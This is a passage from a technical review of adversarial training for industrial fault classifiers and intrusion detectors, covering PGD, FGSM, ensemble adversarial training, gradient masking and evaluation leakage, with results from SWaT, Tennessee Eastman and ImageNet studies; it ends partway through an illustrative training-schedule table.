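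*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that made PGD a standard attack, expresses adversarial training as a single objective:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} l(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f_θ for the model, l for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the trainer's search for the parameters that keep this worst loss low.

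Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training samples.
2. Attack the current model with FGSM or PGD to get an altered copy of each sample.
3. Compute the loss on the altered copies, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten-step PGD multiplies the total for training by roughly eleven. FGSM only about doubles it. The trained model runs as fast as before.

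Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.05 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so a model that withstands the larger budget must also withstand the smaller one. If a model seems to withstand the larger budget but fails at the smaller one, the attack used in training did not find the worst perturbations.

Decision trees and random forests don't learn in small steps, so engineers can't generate new adversarial examples for each batch. They can approximate the procedure by retraining the whole model, attacking it, adding the resulting examples to the training data, and repeating until new attacks cause few additional errors.

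### Attack, budget, share and labels

The min-max objective uses only altered data. Many studies keep the original data as well and minimise a mixed loss, which Pozdnyakov and colleagues write as

L = l(f(x), y) + λ·l(f(x′), y)

The first term rewards correct answers on the clean input x, and the second rewards them on the altered input x′. An engineer has to make four choices to use this loss.

**Attack.** FGSM takes little compute but tries only one perturbation per sample, always at the full size the budget allows. A network can learn to handle that pattern while remaining weak against others (see the next section). PGD searches more thoroughly and can also produce perturbations smaller than the budget allows.

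**Budget.** The budget ε is the most that an attacker is assumed to change each reading. If ε is too small, training covers only attacks weaker than those the plant may face. If it is too large, training requires the model to separate inputs that it cannot tell apart. Suppose that a faint fault raises only one reading, by 0.2 standard deviations. At ε = 0.15, an attacker can set that reading to 0.1 above normal in both the normal and the faulty state, which produces identical inputs with different labels. In general, no model can reliably separate two sets of readings under attack if they lie within 2ε of each other on every sensor. Training at ε = 0.3 can therefore cost the model its ability to distinguish states that differ by less than 0.6 standard deviations on every sensor, including differences that matter when nobody is attacking.

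**Share of adversarial data.** The coefficient λ sets the balance between clean and altered data. With λ = 1 the two terms count equally, and with λ = 3 the altered data has three quarters of the weight. In one-off augmentation, the number of added records sets this balance. The share varies widely between the industrial studies. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used half, the generated records in the SWaT study by Mustafa and colleagues made up 22% of the training data, and the smallest addition Ahsan and Liu tested was equivalent to about 0.2% of their dataset.

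An altered sample should keep the label that describes the real state of the plant. For example, a window recorded during a leak should still be labeled a leak after an intruder falsifies the tank-level reading. The label needs checking only if the false reading reaches the controller and changes the process. Engineers should also alter samples from every class. If they alter only the attack records, any trace the alteration leaves will appear only in those records, and the model may learn to detect the trace instead of the attack.

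### Settings on the Tennessee Eastman process

Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training on the TCN, the convolutional fault classifier from their benchmark. Each used either FGSM or PGD, with ε either fixed at 0.1 or drawn at random for each sample from a set of values between 0.015 and 0.3.

| Adversarial examples in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
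| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| FGSM, range of ε | 0.78 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| PGD, range of ε | 0.77 |

Training on FGSM examples at a single ε gave little protection, though it appears to take little extra effort. In the reported experiments, a model trained at ε = 0.1 was not protected at 0.05 or 0.2. The failure at 0.2 is unsurprising because training never covered changes that large. The failure at 0.05 is more revealing because a model that had solved the min-max problem at 0.1 would also have withstood attacks at 0.05. A likely explanation is that the network learned to correct for shifts of exactly 0.1, which FGSM always produces.

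Varying ε or using a stronger attack prevents this shortcut, but either change lowers clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points. For their final comparison, the researchers chose PGD with ε varied over the whole range because it gave the best protection across attack types. After this training, the TCN's accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.77 under all six attacks at every reported budget. The other two networks behaved almost identically.

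The 13-point loss needs a closer look before anyone accepts it. The model may have stopped recognising about four of the 28 faults altogether, or the loss could equally be spread across all of them. Training at budgets up to 0.3 could plausibly make the model miss faint faults, for the reason given above.

The researchers attribute the loss to the large number of adversarial examples, which make it harder for the network to learn the patterns that identify faults. If so, a smaller λ or a narrower range of ε should recover some of it. A plant whose threat model rules out changes above 0.1 has no reason to train with ε up to 0.3.

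### Combining adversarial training with quantisation

Pozdnyakov and colleagues also propose combining FGSM training with quantisation, which rounds readings to a fixed grid. During training, they alter the data with FGSM at ε = 0.1, round the result and give it to the network with the correct labels. They expected rounding to weaken the attack, making it easier for the network to learn from the altered data. The method needs no second model and little extra computation.

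With 32 levels, the TCN's clean accuracy was 0.79. With 256 levels it was 0.89, almost as high as without any defence. The 256-level version held up well against most attacks, but not against PGD with larger budgets:

| Attack on the 256-level mix | ε = 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
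| PGD | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The surrogate attack lowered accuracy more at ε = 0.03 than at ε = 0.12. An attacker who can shift readings by up to 0.12 can also choose to shift them by only 0.03, so the model's accuracy at the larger budget is at most 0.70, even before counting PGD. The lower accuracy at 0.03 suggests that the network is most robust to changes close to the 0.1 used in training. At ε = 0.03, the surrogate attack also lowered accuracy more than either attack with full access to the model, which usually means that the model's gradients have become misleading.

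This is clearer with the MLP. At ε = 0.3, the MLP trained on the mix scored 0.84 under white-box FGSM but only 0.52 under FGSM run on a surrogate. Anyone who had tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it was barely affected.

The researchers' explanation fits 32 levels better than 256. If the levels cover the range from −4 to 4 standard deviations, 256 of them are only 0.03 apart, so a shift of 0.1 moves every reading by about three levels and rounding removes very little of the attack. The mix may work for some other reason. An engineer who wants to use it should vary the number of levels and the training attack separately to find out which matters.

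### Budgets that do not match the attack

A defence trained on changes of one size or kind may fail on another, as in the Tennessee Eastman result. Jia and colleagues measured this directly for the SWaT and WADI water testbeds. They trained a second model, either a small neural network or a random forest, to recognise records that an attacker had altered, and did not retrain the original anomaly detector. The second model's training data was half original and half adversarial.

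The researchers used a gradient method similar to FGSM to make four versions of the adversarial records. They changed the sensor readings by 1% or 10%, with or without also changing the actuator states, and tested each trained model on all four versions. The table gives the neural network's accuracy on SWaT, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on: sensors 1% | Sensors 10% | Sensors 1% and actuators | Sensors 10% and actuators |
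|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sensors 1% and actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sensors 10% and actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on 10% changes to the sensors recognised none of the 1% changes. Training on the 1% changes worked much better for recognising the 10% changes, because larger changes of the same kind are easier to detect. The models trained with altered actuators missed every attack that changed only sensors. They had evidently learned to rely on the actuator values, which were enough to identify the attacks in their training data.

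The random forest was more reliable. On SWaT, the version trained on 1% sensor changes scored 0.99 on all four kinds of attack, and on WADI every version scored at least 0.99 in every test. But on SWaT, the version trained on 10% sensor changes again scored 0.50 on the 1% changes. Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to build without information about the attack.

When engineers plot accuracy against the attack budget ε, a mismatch with the training budget shows up as a dip or a cliff, because the model does well near the training budget and poorly elsewhere. They must therefore also test at budgets below the training budget, where the changes are small and hard for a tampering detector to catch. A fault classifier has to name the right fault despite the changes, so engineers need to test it at large budgets too.

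The threat model may require examples that no small ε would produce. In the fictional paper mill, the intruder reports a constant tank level, which ends up 7.2 standard deviations from the true level. The engineers can make suitable training data without gradients by taking recordings or simulations of leaks, freezing the level reading, leaving the pressure from PLC B unchanged and labelling the result "leak". This teaches the model to recognise the contradiction between the level and pressure readings, which the intruder can't hide.

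### Examples the plant could not produce

FGSM and PGD do not account for how pumps and valves work. Jia and colleagues ran their altered SWaT records through the plant's rule checker, which has 23 fixed rules about which sensor and actuator values can occur together, and it caught 88.12% of the attacks. Of the detected attacks, 71.28% broke a single rule, which requires two pumps to be in a certain state within two seconds of a chemical reading falling below 240.

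Training on such records wastes effort on attacks that an existing check would stop. It can also do harm, because the model can learn to rely on impossible combinations of states, which are easy to spot. This probably happened to the neural networks in the table above that relied on altered actuators. A model with this problem recognises the generated examples almost perfectly but misses altered records that pass the plant's own checks.

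The simplest remedy is to discard the examples that break a rule, but this may leave few. Jia and colleagues instead repaired theirs with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and randomly changes the best candidates found so far. The algorithm kept the altered sensor readings and looked for actuator states that satisfied the rules with the smallest further change. The repaired attacks still cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% without an attack to 39.56%. The researchers didn't include the repaired attacks in their tests of the defence, although these are the ones a defender would most want tested.

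Passing a rule checker doesn't make a record physically possible, because the rules cover only some of the plant's behaviour. Engineers can enforce several other limits when they create the examples:

- Change only the signals that the threat model puts within the attacker's reach.
- Keep actuator states at values that the software accepts.
- Alter the continuous recording first and cut it into windows afterwards, so that overlapping windows agree.

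The exceptions are impossible values that the software accepts, such as the non-integer switch states in Erba and Tippenhauer's test. These belong in the training data unless an earlier check rejects them.

### Losing the rare classes

Training lowers the average loss over all records, so a class that makes up 1% of the data has only 1% of the weight in that average. Adding adversarial examples of a common class reduces that share further. Moving a decision boundary may then lower the average loss if it corrects many adversarial examples, even if it misclassifies every record in the rare class.

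Ahsan and Liu retrained their industrial-network detectors on the harmless messages they had crafted to cause false alarms. In a one-off augmentation, they added 5, 10 or 25 crafted messages, labelled "benign", for every 100 original MQTT messages, and kept 20% of the data for testing. Every retrained model classified the crafted messages correctly, even with the smallest addition.

The accuracy of one detector, which combined a convolutional network and an LSTM, fell to about 52.2% when only 5 of every 100 training messages were crafted. The researchers suggest that its 18 input features were too few. With so few, the model may have been unable to separate the crafted messages from real attacks without changing many other decisions.

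The damage to another detector, DCNNBiLSTM, was harder to see because its overall accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, while its results on individual attack types changed drastically. The table compares the original model with the version trained on 10 crafted messages per 100.

| Class | Test records | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 272,800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Port scanning | 3,995 | 0.68 | 0 |
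| SQL injection | 10,165 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Password attack | 9,987 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Flooding over TCP | 10,012 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprinting | 171 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The model stopped predicting port scanning, in which an intruder probes a network for open services. Port scans make up about 1% of the test data, so missing all of them can lower overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the benign class, which makes up 71% of the data.

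These figures are consistent with larger classes swamping a rare one, but Ahsan and Liu point out that four attack types with even fewer records, including fingerprinting, survived retraining. Imbalance may therefore not be the cause. The model labelled the port scans as TCP flooding, as it had with about half of them before retraining, so they still raised an alarm. The similarity between the two classes probably mattered at least as much as their size.

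The change in SQL injection and password attacks may be less serious than it appears, because neither model could tell the two classes apart. The original model labelled most password attacks as SQL injection, while the retrained model labelled about 73% of SQL injections as password attacks. Retraining moved an almost arbitrary boundary between the classes, and the total number of correct answers across the two hardly changed.

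To help separate these explanations, engineers can retrain the model several times on the original data alone, using different random starting values, and see how much the results for each class vary. Only changes beyond that range are likely to come from the adversarial examples.

As with dimensionality reduction, engineers can find this failure by comparing recall for every class before and after adding the adversarial examples. A plant should also set a minimum recall for the faults it must not miss. If a class falls below its minimum, the engineers can give its records more weight in the loss, add adversarial examples of that class too, or reduce λ. None of these will help if the attacker's budget is large enough to make two classes identical.

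### Test data in the training set

An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a real record. If the copy is in the training data and the original is in the test set, the model has already trained on nearly the same record and label, so the test no longer measures how it would handle a new attack.

Anthi and colleagues illustrate the risk in a study of the power-system data published in 2021. They randomly assigned about 60% of the records to training and 40% to testing, then balanced the training set so that it had 13,725 attacks and as many harmless records. They also reduced the number of attacks in the test set, which left about 3,600 attacks and 8,989 harmless records. Their models were a random forest and J48, a single decision tree. The grey-box attacker, an insider, ran JSMA on a neural-network surrogate. The researchers varied how strongly JSMA changed each feature and how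 many features it changed.

On the unaltered test set, the random forest had an F1 score of 0.61 and J48 had 0.60. The most harmful settings lowered the forest's score by 6 percentage points and J48's by 11. Many other settings raised the forest's score, so the altered attacks were easier to recognise than the originals. An attack altered using a surrogate model isn't necessarily adversarial for the real model, and engineers should check that it is before using it for training.

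The researchers added a random 10% of the altered attacks from the most harmful setting to the training data. They repeated this with ten different samples and averaged the results. The random forest's scores rose for every combination of JSMA settings, but only about 30% of J48's scores improved substantially. At selected settings, the random forest reached 0.76 and J48 reached 0.80.

These gains are probably overstated. The examples added to the training data were altered copies of records in the test set, and the test included the same records altered with other settings. The researchers left the setting used for training out of the test, but that doesn't remove the overlap. In the example they print, two quite different JSMA settings produce identical values for all five features shown.

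The scores also raise doubts. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, yet the retrained forest scored 0.76 on altered attacks, higher than the original forest's 0.61 on unaltered ones. The original forest had scored 0.94 in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the training data and tests on the remaining tenth. A random split should not produce a drop from 0.94 to 0.61, so the training and test sets probably differed in some way other than the attack.

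The 2020 preprint by Anthi and colleagues contains another possible clue. It shows four feature values before and after the mildest attack, and each altered value matches the original rounded to three significant figures. For example, 0.764515 became 0.765. If the altered attacks had fewer digits than the harmless records, a decision tree could have learned to recognise the rounding. Four values are too few to tell whether this happened, but researchers can easily check for it in any study that alters only one class.

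In the preprint, the attack lowered the two scores by larger amounts, 16 and 20 points. That version used a different test set and added a single 20% sample of the altered attacks. The published figures are better to cite.

In 2025, Mustafa and colleagues instead used adversarial examples to replace missing recordings of attacks. They ran JSMA on the SWaT attack recordings to generate 112,480 altered records, which they added to 410,400 records of normal operation. They then trained three tree-based classifiers and tested them on the unaltered attack recordings, which contain 396,019 normal records and 53,900 from attacks.

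| Classifier | Accuracy | Attack records found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, best run | 95% | 34,060 of 53,900 (63%) |
| Single decision tree, best run | 95% | 31,973 of 53,900 (59%) |
| Random forest | 88% | 0 of 53,900 |

The random forest classified every record as normal and was still 88% accurate. The paper's table lists its recall as 1.0 because the researchers calculated recall for the normal class. The single tree's results varied widely between runs. It found 59% of the attack records in its best run and only 46 records in its worst. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was consistent across runs and raised no false alarms.

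Mustafa and colleagues stress that they never trained on the attack recordings directly. But the generated records came from the same 36 attacks used in the test, so the models were trained on altered versions of them. Even so, the best model missed 37% of the attack records, and it might miss more from an attack that wasn't in its training data even in altered form. The researchers also didn't test the retrained models against new adversarial examples, so their results provide little evidence about how well the models resist evasion.

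Leakage shows when a model does well on the generated examples but much worse on a recording from another day or another attack. Industrial data makes it easy to cause by accident. SWaT records a reading every second, and neighbouring records are almost identical, so a random split places near-copies on both sides even before anyone alters them. A safer procedure is:

1. Divide the recordings by date, simulation run or attack, and keep each whole event on one side of the split.
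2. Make training examples only from the training recordings.
3. Choose ε, λ and the attack settings on separate validation recordings.
4. After the final retraining, make new examples against the finished model from the test recordings.

For SWaT, this could mean generating examples from 24 of the 36 attacks and testing on the other 12. The result would probably be lower than 95%, but it would give a plant a better estimate of how well the model would handle a new attack.

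## Ensemble adversarial training: learning from attacks on other models

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained an MLP on FGSM examples with rounded readings. It withstood FGSM much better when the attack used its own gradients than when it used a surrogate's. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in image classifiers and attributed it to training on attacks made from the model's own gradients, which lets a model lower its training loss by making those gradients useless for crafting attacks, without becoming robust.

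Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial training examples by attacking other models, whose parameters stay fixed. Despite its name, the method produces a single model. Combining the outputs of several models is a different defence, which the next section covers.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Training with FGSM replaces this worst case with the result of one gradient step:

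min_θ E[ l(f_θ(x_FGSM), y) ], where x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ l(f_θ(x), y))

The parameters θ have two effects here. They determine how the model classifies the altered input, and through the gradient they also determine which altered input the model receives. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reach a low training loss in two very different ways. At the robust minimum, no input within the budget has a high loss:

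l(f(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} l(f(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

At the degenerate minimum, the FGSM example has a low loss, but other inputs within the budget have a high one:

l(f(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} l(f(x + δ), y)

The training loss can be equally low at both, so an engineer who watches only the loss can't tell which one the model has reached.

Suppose a model detects a fault from one reading, and lowering that reading by 0.1 makes it output "normal". In an ordinary model, the loss rises steadily as the reading falls, so FGSM lowers the reading and causes the error. Now suppose training has left a tiny kink in the loss, so that within 0.001 of the recorded value the loss rises slightly as the reading rises. FGSM computes its gradient inside the kink, so it raises the reading by 0.1 and fails, even though lowering it by 0.1 would still cause the error.

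Tramèr and colleagues found such kinks in a version of Inception v3, a convolutional network, that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained for an earlier paper. The training used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the model scores as least likely, changing each pixel by up to a sixteenth of its range. On 1,000 test images, this single step produced about 19% as much loss as an iterative attack against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much against the adversarially trained one.

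The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so a flat loss was not the reason. But the gradient pointed in a less useful direction. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

The network had also done more than memorise the attack it trained on, since single-step examples made on it were weak even against networks with no defence. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made on the ordinary Inception v3.

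### The random-step attack

Because the kinks lie very close to the original input, an attacker can step away from them before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ l(f(x′), y))

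"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" sets α, the size of the random step, to ε/2. In the one-reading example with a budget of 0.1, the random step moves the reading up or down by 0.05. Both positions lie outside the kink, so the gradient step now lowers the reading by 0.05. If the random step went down, the total change is −0.1 and the model makes the error. If it went up, the reading returns to where it started. The attack works half the time, whereas FGSM never does.

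If the score were linear in many inputs, adding the random step would roughly halve FGSM's effect, because about half the inputs would move by the full ε in the harmful direction and the other half would end up unchanged. On ImageNet, the random step instead made the attack stronger. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images, using the least-likely-class variant of each attack.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
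|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Starting the attack with a random step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The lower figure had suggested almost complete protection, because the network made errors on 22.0% of unaltered images. On this network, starting with a random step also worked better than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the attack than a random one.

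Attackers without access to the model could also get past the defence. Single-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on 36.3% of images, compared with 26.6% for examples made on the trained network itself. Adding the random step to the Inception v4 attack lowered the error rate to 31.4%, because the resulting examples transfer less well.

Training on random-step examples does not solve the problem either. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the model classified more than 90% of random-step examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

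### How the method works

Ensemble adversarial training stops the model from influencing all of its own training examples:

1. Train one or more source models in the ordinary way and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch, choose a source at random from the frozen models and the model in training.
3. Attack that source with a single-step method, and replace half the batch with the resulting examples, keeping the correct labels.
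4. Update only the model in training.
5. After training, test the model with examples made on held-out models, which played no part in the earlier steps.

A model in training can't weaken an attack on a frozen model, so it can lower its loss on the resulting examples only by classifying them correctly. The method relies on transfer, because examples from a frozen model are little more than noisy data unless they also tend to fool the model in training.

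Frozen models add little computation. Their gradients depend only on the original samples, so engineers can compute them once for the whole training set. With three sources of attacks, including the model being trained, only about one batch in three requires a new attack gradient. Batches therefore take less computation on average than in ordinary FGSM training, but training requires more of them. Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 for 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 in the earlier work. They attribute the slower progress to harder examples and smaller batches.

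### The theorem and its condition

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and then have to work on another. Informally, if the model is robust against the fixed attacks used in training, its error under a future black-box attack is bounded, provided that the future attacker is not "much stronger" on average than the training ones. The formal version states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

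|R_train − R_future| ≤ D + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/η)/N))

R_train is the average loss on the N adversarial examples used in training, and R_future is the expected loss under the future attack. C_N measures how easily this family of models can fit random labels. Both C_N and the last term shrink as N grows.

The discrepancy D does not shrink with more data. Two models from the family may agree at different rates on examples from a training attack and examples from the future attack. The largest difference that any pair of models can produce is the discrepancy for that training attack, and D is the average over all the training attacks. For example, if two models agree on 95% of the examples made on a fixed MLP but on only 60% of those from a new attack, the discrepancy for that training attack is at least 0.35. The theorem then allows the error under the new attack to be 35 percentage points higher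 than in training.

A plant can't measure D for an attack it has never seen. D is also probably large for most new attacks, because flexible neural networks can disagree in so many ways, and the bound would then be too loose to be numerically useful. The theorem explains when robustness should carry over to new attackers, but it does not certify a particular budget or cover white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues rely on experiments to assess how robust their large models are.

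### Results on photographs

The researchers applied the method to Inception v3 with two or three fixed sources, and to Inception ResNet v2 with two. The held-out models were Inception v4 and two residual networks. They ran five attacks on each of these three models and on all three together, and reported the highest of the 20 error rates.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
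|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, standard adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
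| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training lowered the worst black-box error by about seven points on both networks. It raised clean error by 2.2 points on Inception v3 with three sources and by 0.4 points on Inception ResNet v2.

White-box attacks remained a serious weakness. Iterative and random-step attacks succeeded about as often as they did against standard adversarial training, where the random-step attack had caused a 64.8% error rate on Inception v3. The error rate under the white-box single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3% with three fixed source models, a setup in which only a quarter of the adversarial examples came from the network's own gradients.

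The third fixed source lowered the worst black-box error by only 0.6 points, about as much as the statistical uncertainty for 10,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model being trained, and that more varied sources add little. The gradients did become more informative, as the single-step attack achieved 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two fixed sources and 18% with three, close to the 19% for an ordinary network.

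The held-out models were quite similar to the training sources. Inception v4 belongs to the same family as Inception v3, and the fixed sources already included a residual network. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about attackers whose surrogate has a very different design. It was still demanding in another respect, because the simulated attackers had the target's full training data.

### When a fixed source makes things worse

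The researchers repeated the experiment on handwritten digits with four small networks. The fixed source was either another copy of the same design or three models of different designs. The table gives the worst error over 12 transferred attacks.

| Network | Standard adversarial training | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (A) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Convolutional with input dropout (B) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
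| Convolutional (C) | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| Fully connected (D) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Training with a single fixed source made the fully connected network less robust. Its average error over the 12 attacks also rose, from 23.5% to 28.0%. With three sources, the average error fell to 15.6%. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network had stayed close to linear during standard adversarial training, so it was less prone to the degenerate minimum and the method had less to correct.

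Network B also largely avoided the problem because it uses input dropout, which randomly removes a share of the input values during training. Dropout probably varies the perturbations that the network trains on, much as extra sources do. It is easy to add to a fault classifier, but it helped the other three designs only slightly, and earlier work had found that it greatly lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

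Many industrial fault classifiers are small, fully connected networks like D. Engineers who use one should first check whether standard adversarial training has masked its gradients, using the tests in the section on testing a defended model. If it has not, training on attacks from a single fixed source model may do more harm than good.

### Stronger transferred attacks

The method did well in a 2017 competition on adversarial examples at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks without being able to query the defences, and the organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The test images were deliberately easy, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack.

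The researchers then published the model, which allowed other teams to attack it with full knowledge. Most of the final defences built on it. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3% accuracy, but fell as low as 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry made random changes to each image before passing it to the published model, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack. A plant should give worst-case accuracy more weight than the average, because an intruder needs only one attack that works.

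Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, later fooled all three ImageNet models from the table above using only transferred examples. They observed that defended networks base their decisions on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. A perturbation that closely follows one ordinary network's gradient therefore transfers badly to a defended one.

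The attack looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the same image. Convolutional networks respond almost identically to an image and a copy shifted by a few pixels, so the attack can compute a single gradient, which is faster than computing one for every copy. It then shifts that gradient in all directions and takes a weighted average, with less weight on larger shifts.

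The researchers combined this with two existing techniques. Momentum adds up the gradients from successive steps, so no single step has too much influence. Random resizing and padding vary the image before each gradient computation. The researchers made the adversarial examples on four ordinary networks at once and tested the attack on 1,000 images. The table gives the error rates of the defended networks.

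| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed sources | Inception v3, three fixed sources | Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Random resizing and padding, with averaging over shifts | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Across these three models and five other defences, the strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. Two of the attackers' four surrogate networks had the same designs as fixed sources used to train the defended models, so the attackers did not need an unfamiliar kind of surrogate. Their attack algorithm, however, was much better than the single gradient step used in training. The theorem's condition excludes this kind of stronger attacker. A defender should therefore vary the attack method in training, as well as the source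 models.

A similar idea might work on sensor data. Because an intruder can falsify each reading only once in overlapping windows, a perturbation averaged over time shifts would suit them better than one made for a single window. Dong and colleagues tested only photographs, so their results don't show how well such an attack would transfer between fault classifiers.

### Tests on network traffic and engine data

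Direct tests of the method outside image recognition are rare. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), a doctoral thesis, applied it to three neural intrusion detectors for general computer networks, not plant networks. The detectors were trained on examples from white-box attacks, then tested against five black-box attacks that send repeated queries. Against the trained detectors, these attacks succeeded on average 6.70% of the time in one version of the detection task and 5.78% in another.

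Some failures don't show up in the average. One attack, which estimates the gradient from the detector's outputs, became 12.5% more successful against one of the detectors after the training. The thesis concludes that the method is "not a silver bullet". Between 38% and 53% of the adversarial examples that had fooled each detector before the training still fooled it afterwards.

The thesis combined ensemble adversarial training with two other defences. Most attacks that got past all three needed only one query, because the detector already misclassified the original traffic. This traffic was mainly recordings of infiltration, an intruder's activity inside the network. Adversarial training cannot replace information that a detector needs to recognise an attack, and the researchers had removed three timing features that an attack might alter. When they restored one of them, the detection rate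 for infiltration rose above 97%.

The closest work on industrial sensor data is by Güngör, Rosing and Aksanli, who proposed a form of ensemble adversarial training that promotes diversity in *DENSE-DEFENSE* (2022). In *DODEM* (2023), they reported results for a simpler procedure on NASA's simulated turbofan engines. They retrained seven networks for estimating remaining life, using training data that included FGSM examples made on a fixed convolutional network. These examples made up only 1% of the data.

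The fixed network was trained on a different part of the engine data, with other operating conditions or faults. Gungor and colleagues chose it because examples from such networks did more harm than examples from a network trained on the same part. On one dataset, examples from a network trained on a different part raised the average error of the seven models to 79.9 cycles, compared with 46.7 for a network trained on the same part. A plant with several similar machines could therefore try training source models for one machine on recordings from another of them.

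Retraining lowered the error on altered data by 40% on average and up to 67%. Adding a second fixed network brought no overall gain, consistent with the small benefit from extra sources on ImageNet. Retraining also significantly increased the error on clean data, so the researchers added a detector that sends only suspicious inputs to the retrained model.

This procedure lacks important parts of ensemble adversarial training. The researchers generated the examples once, used no attacks on the models being trained, and did not rotate the sources from batch to batch. Their test may also have been too easy. They describe the test attacks as white-box but made the examples on "pre-trained target models". If these were the models before retraining, the test measured resistance to old examples rather than to a new attack on the retrained models.

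Work from 2025 and 2026 adds little direct evidence, partly because similar names refer to different methods. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines adversarial training with an ensemble of classifiers that decide together. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cites ELAT, a 2022 intrusion-detection system that also pairs ensemble learning with adversarial training. On the SWaT water testbed, Mustafa and colleagues added a single set of generated records to the training data. Good results from these systems do not show that training one model on attacks against fixed source models works. There appears to be no published test of the complete method on an industrial fault classifier or on recordings from a plant's control network.

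### A training schedule for a fault classifier

The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. Engineers want to protect the TCN from the Tennessee Eastman benchmark against intruders who train their own surrogates. They use the benchmark's MLP and GRU as fixed sources and hold out a small transformer for testing. Each batch contains 64 windows, of which 32 remain clean and 32 become adversarial. For every batch, the training program picks the TCN, the MLP or the GRU with equal probability. Over 300 batches, they can expect the following numbers:

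| Source | Batches | Adversarial windows | When to compute the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN in training | 100 | 3,200 | During each batch |
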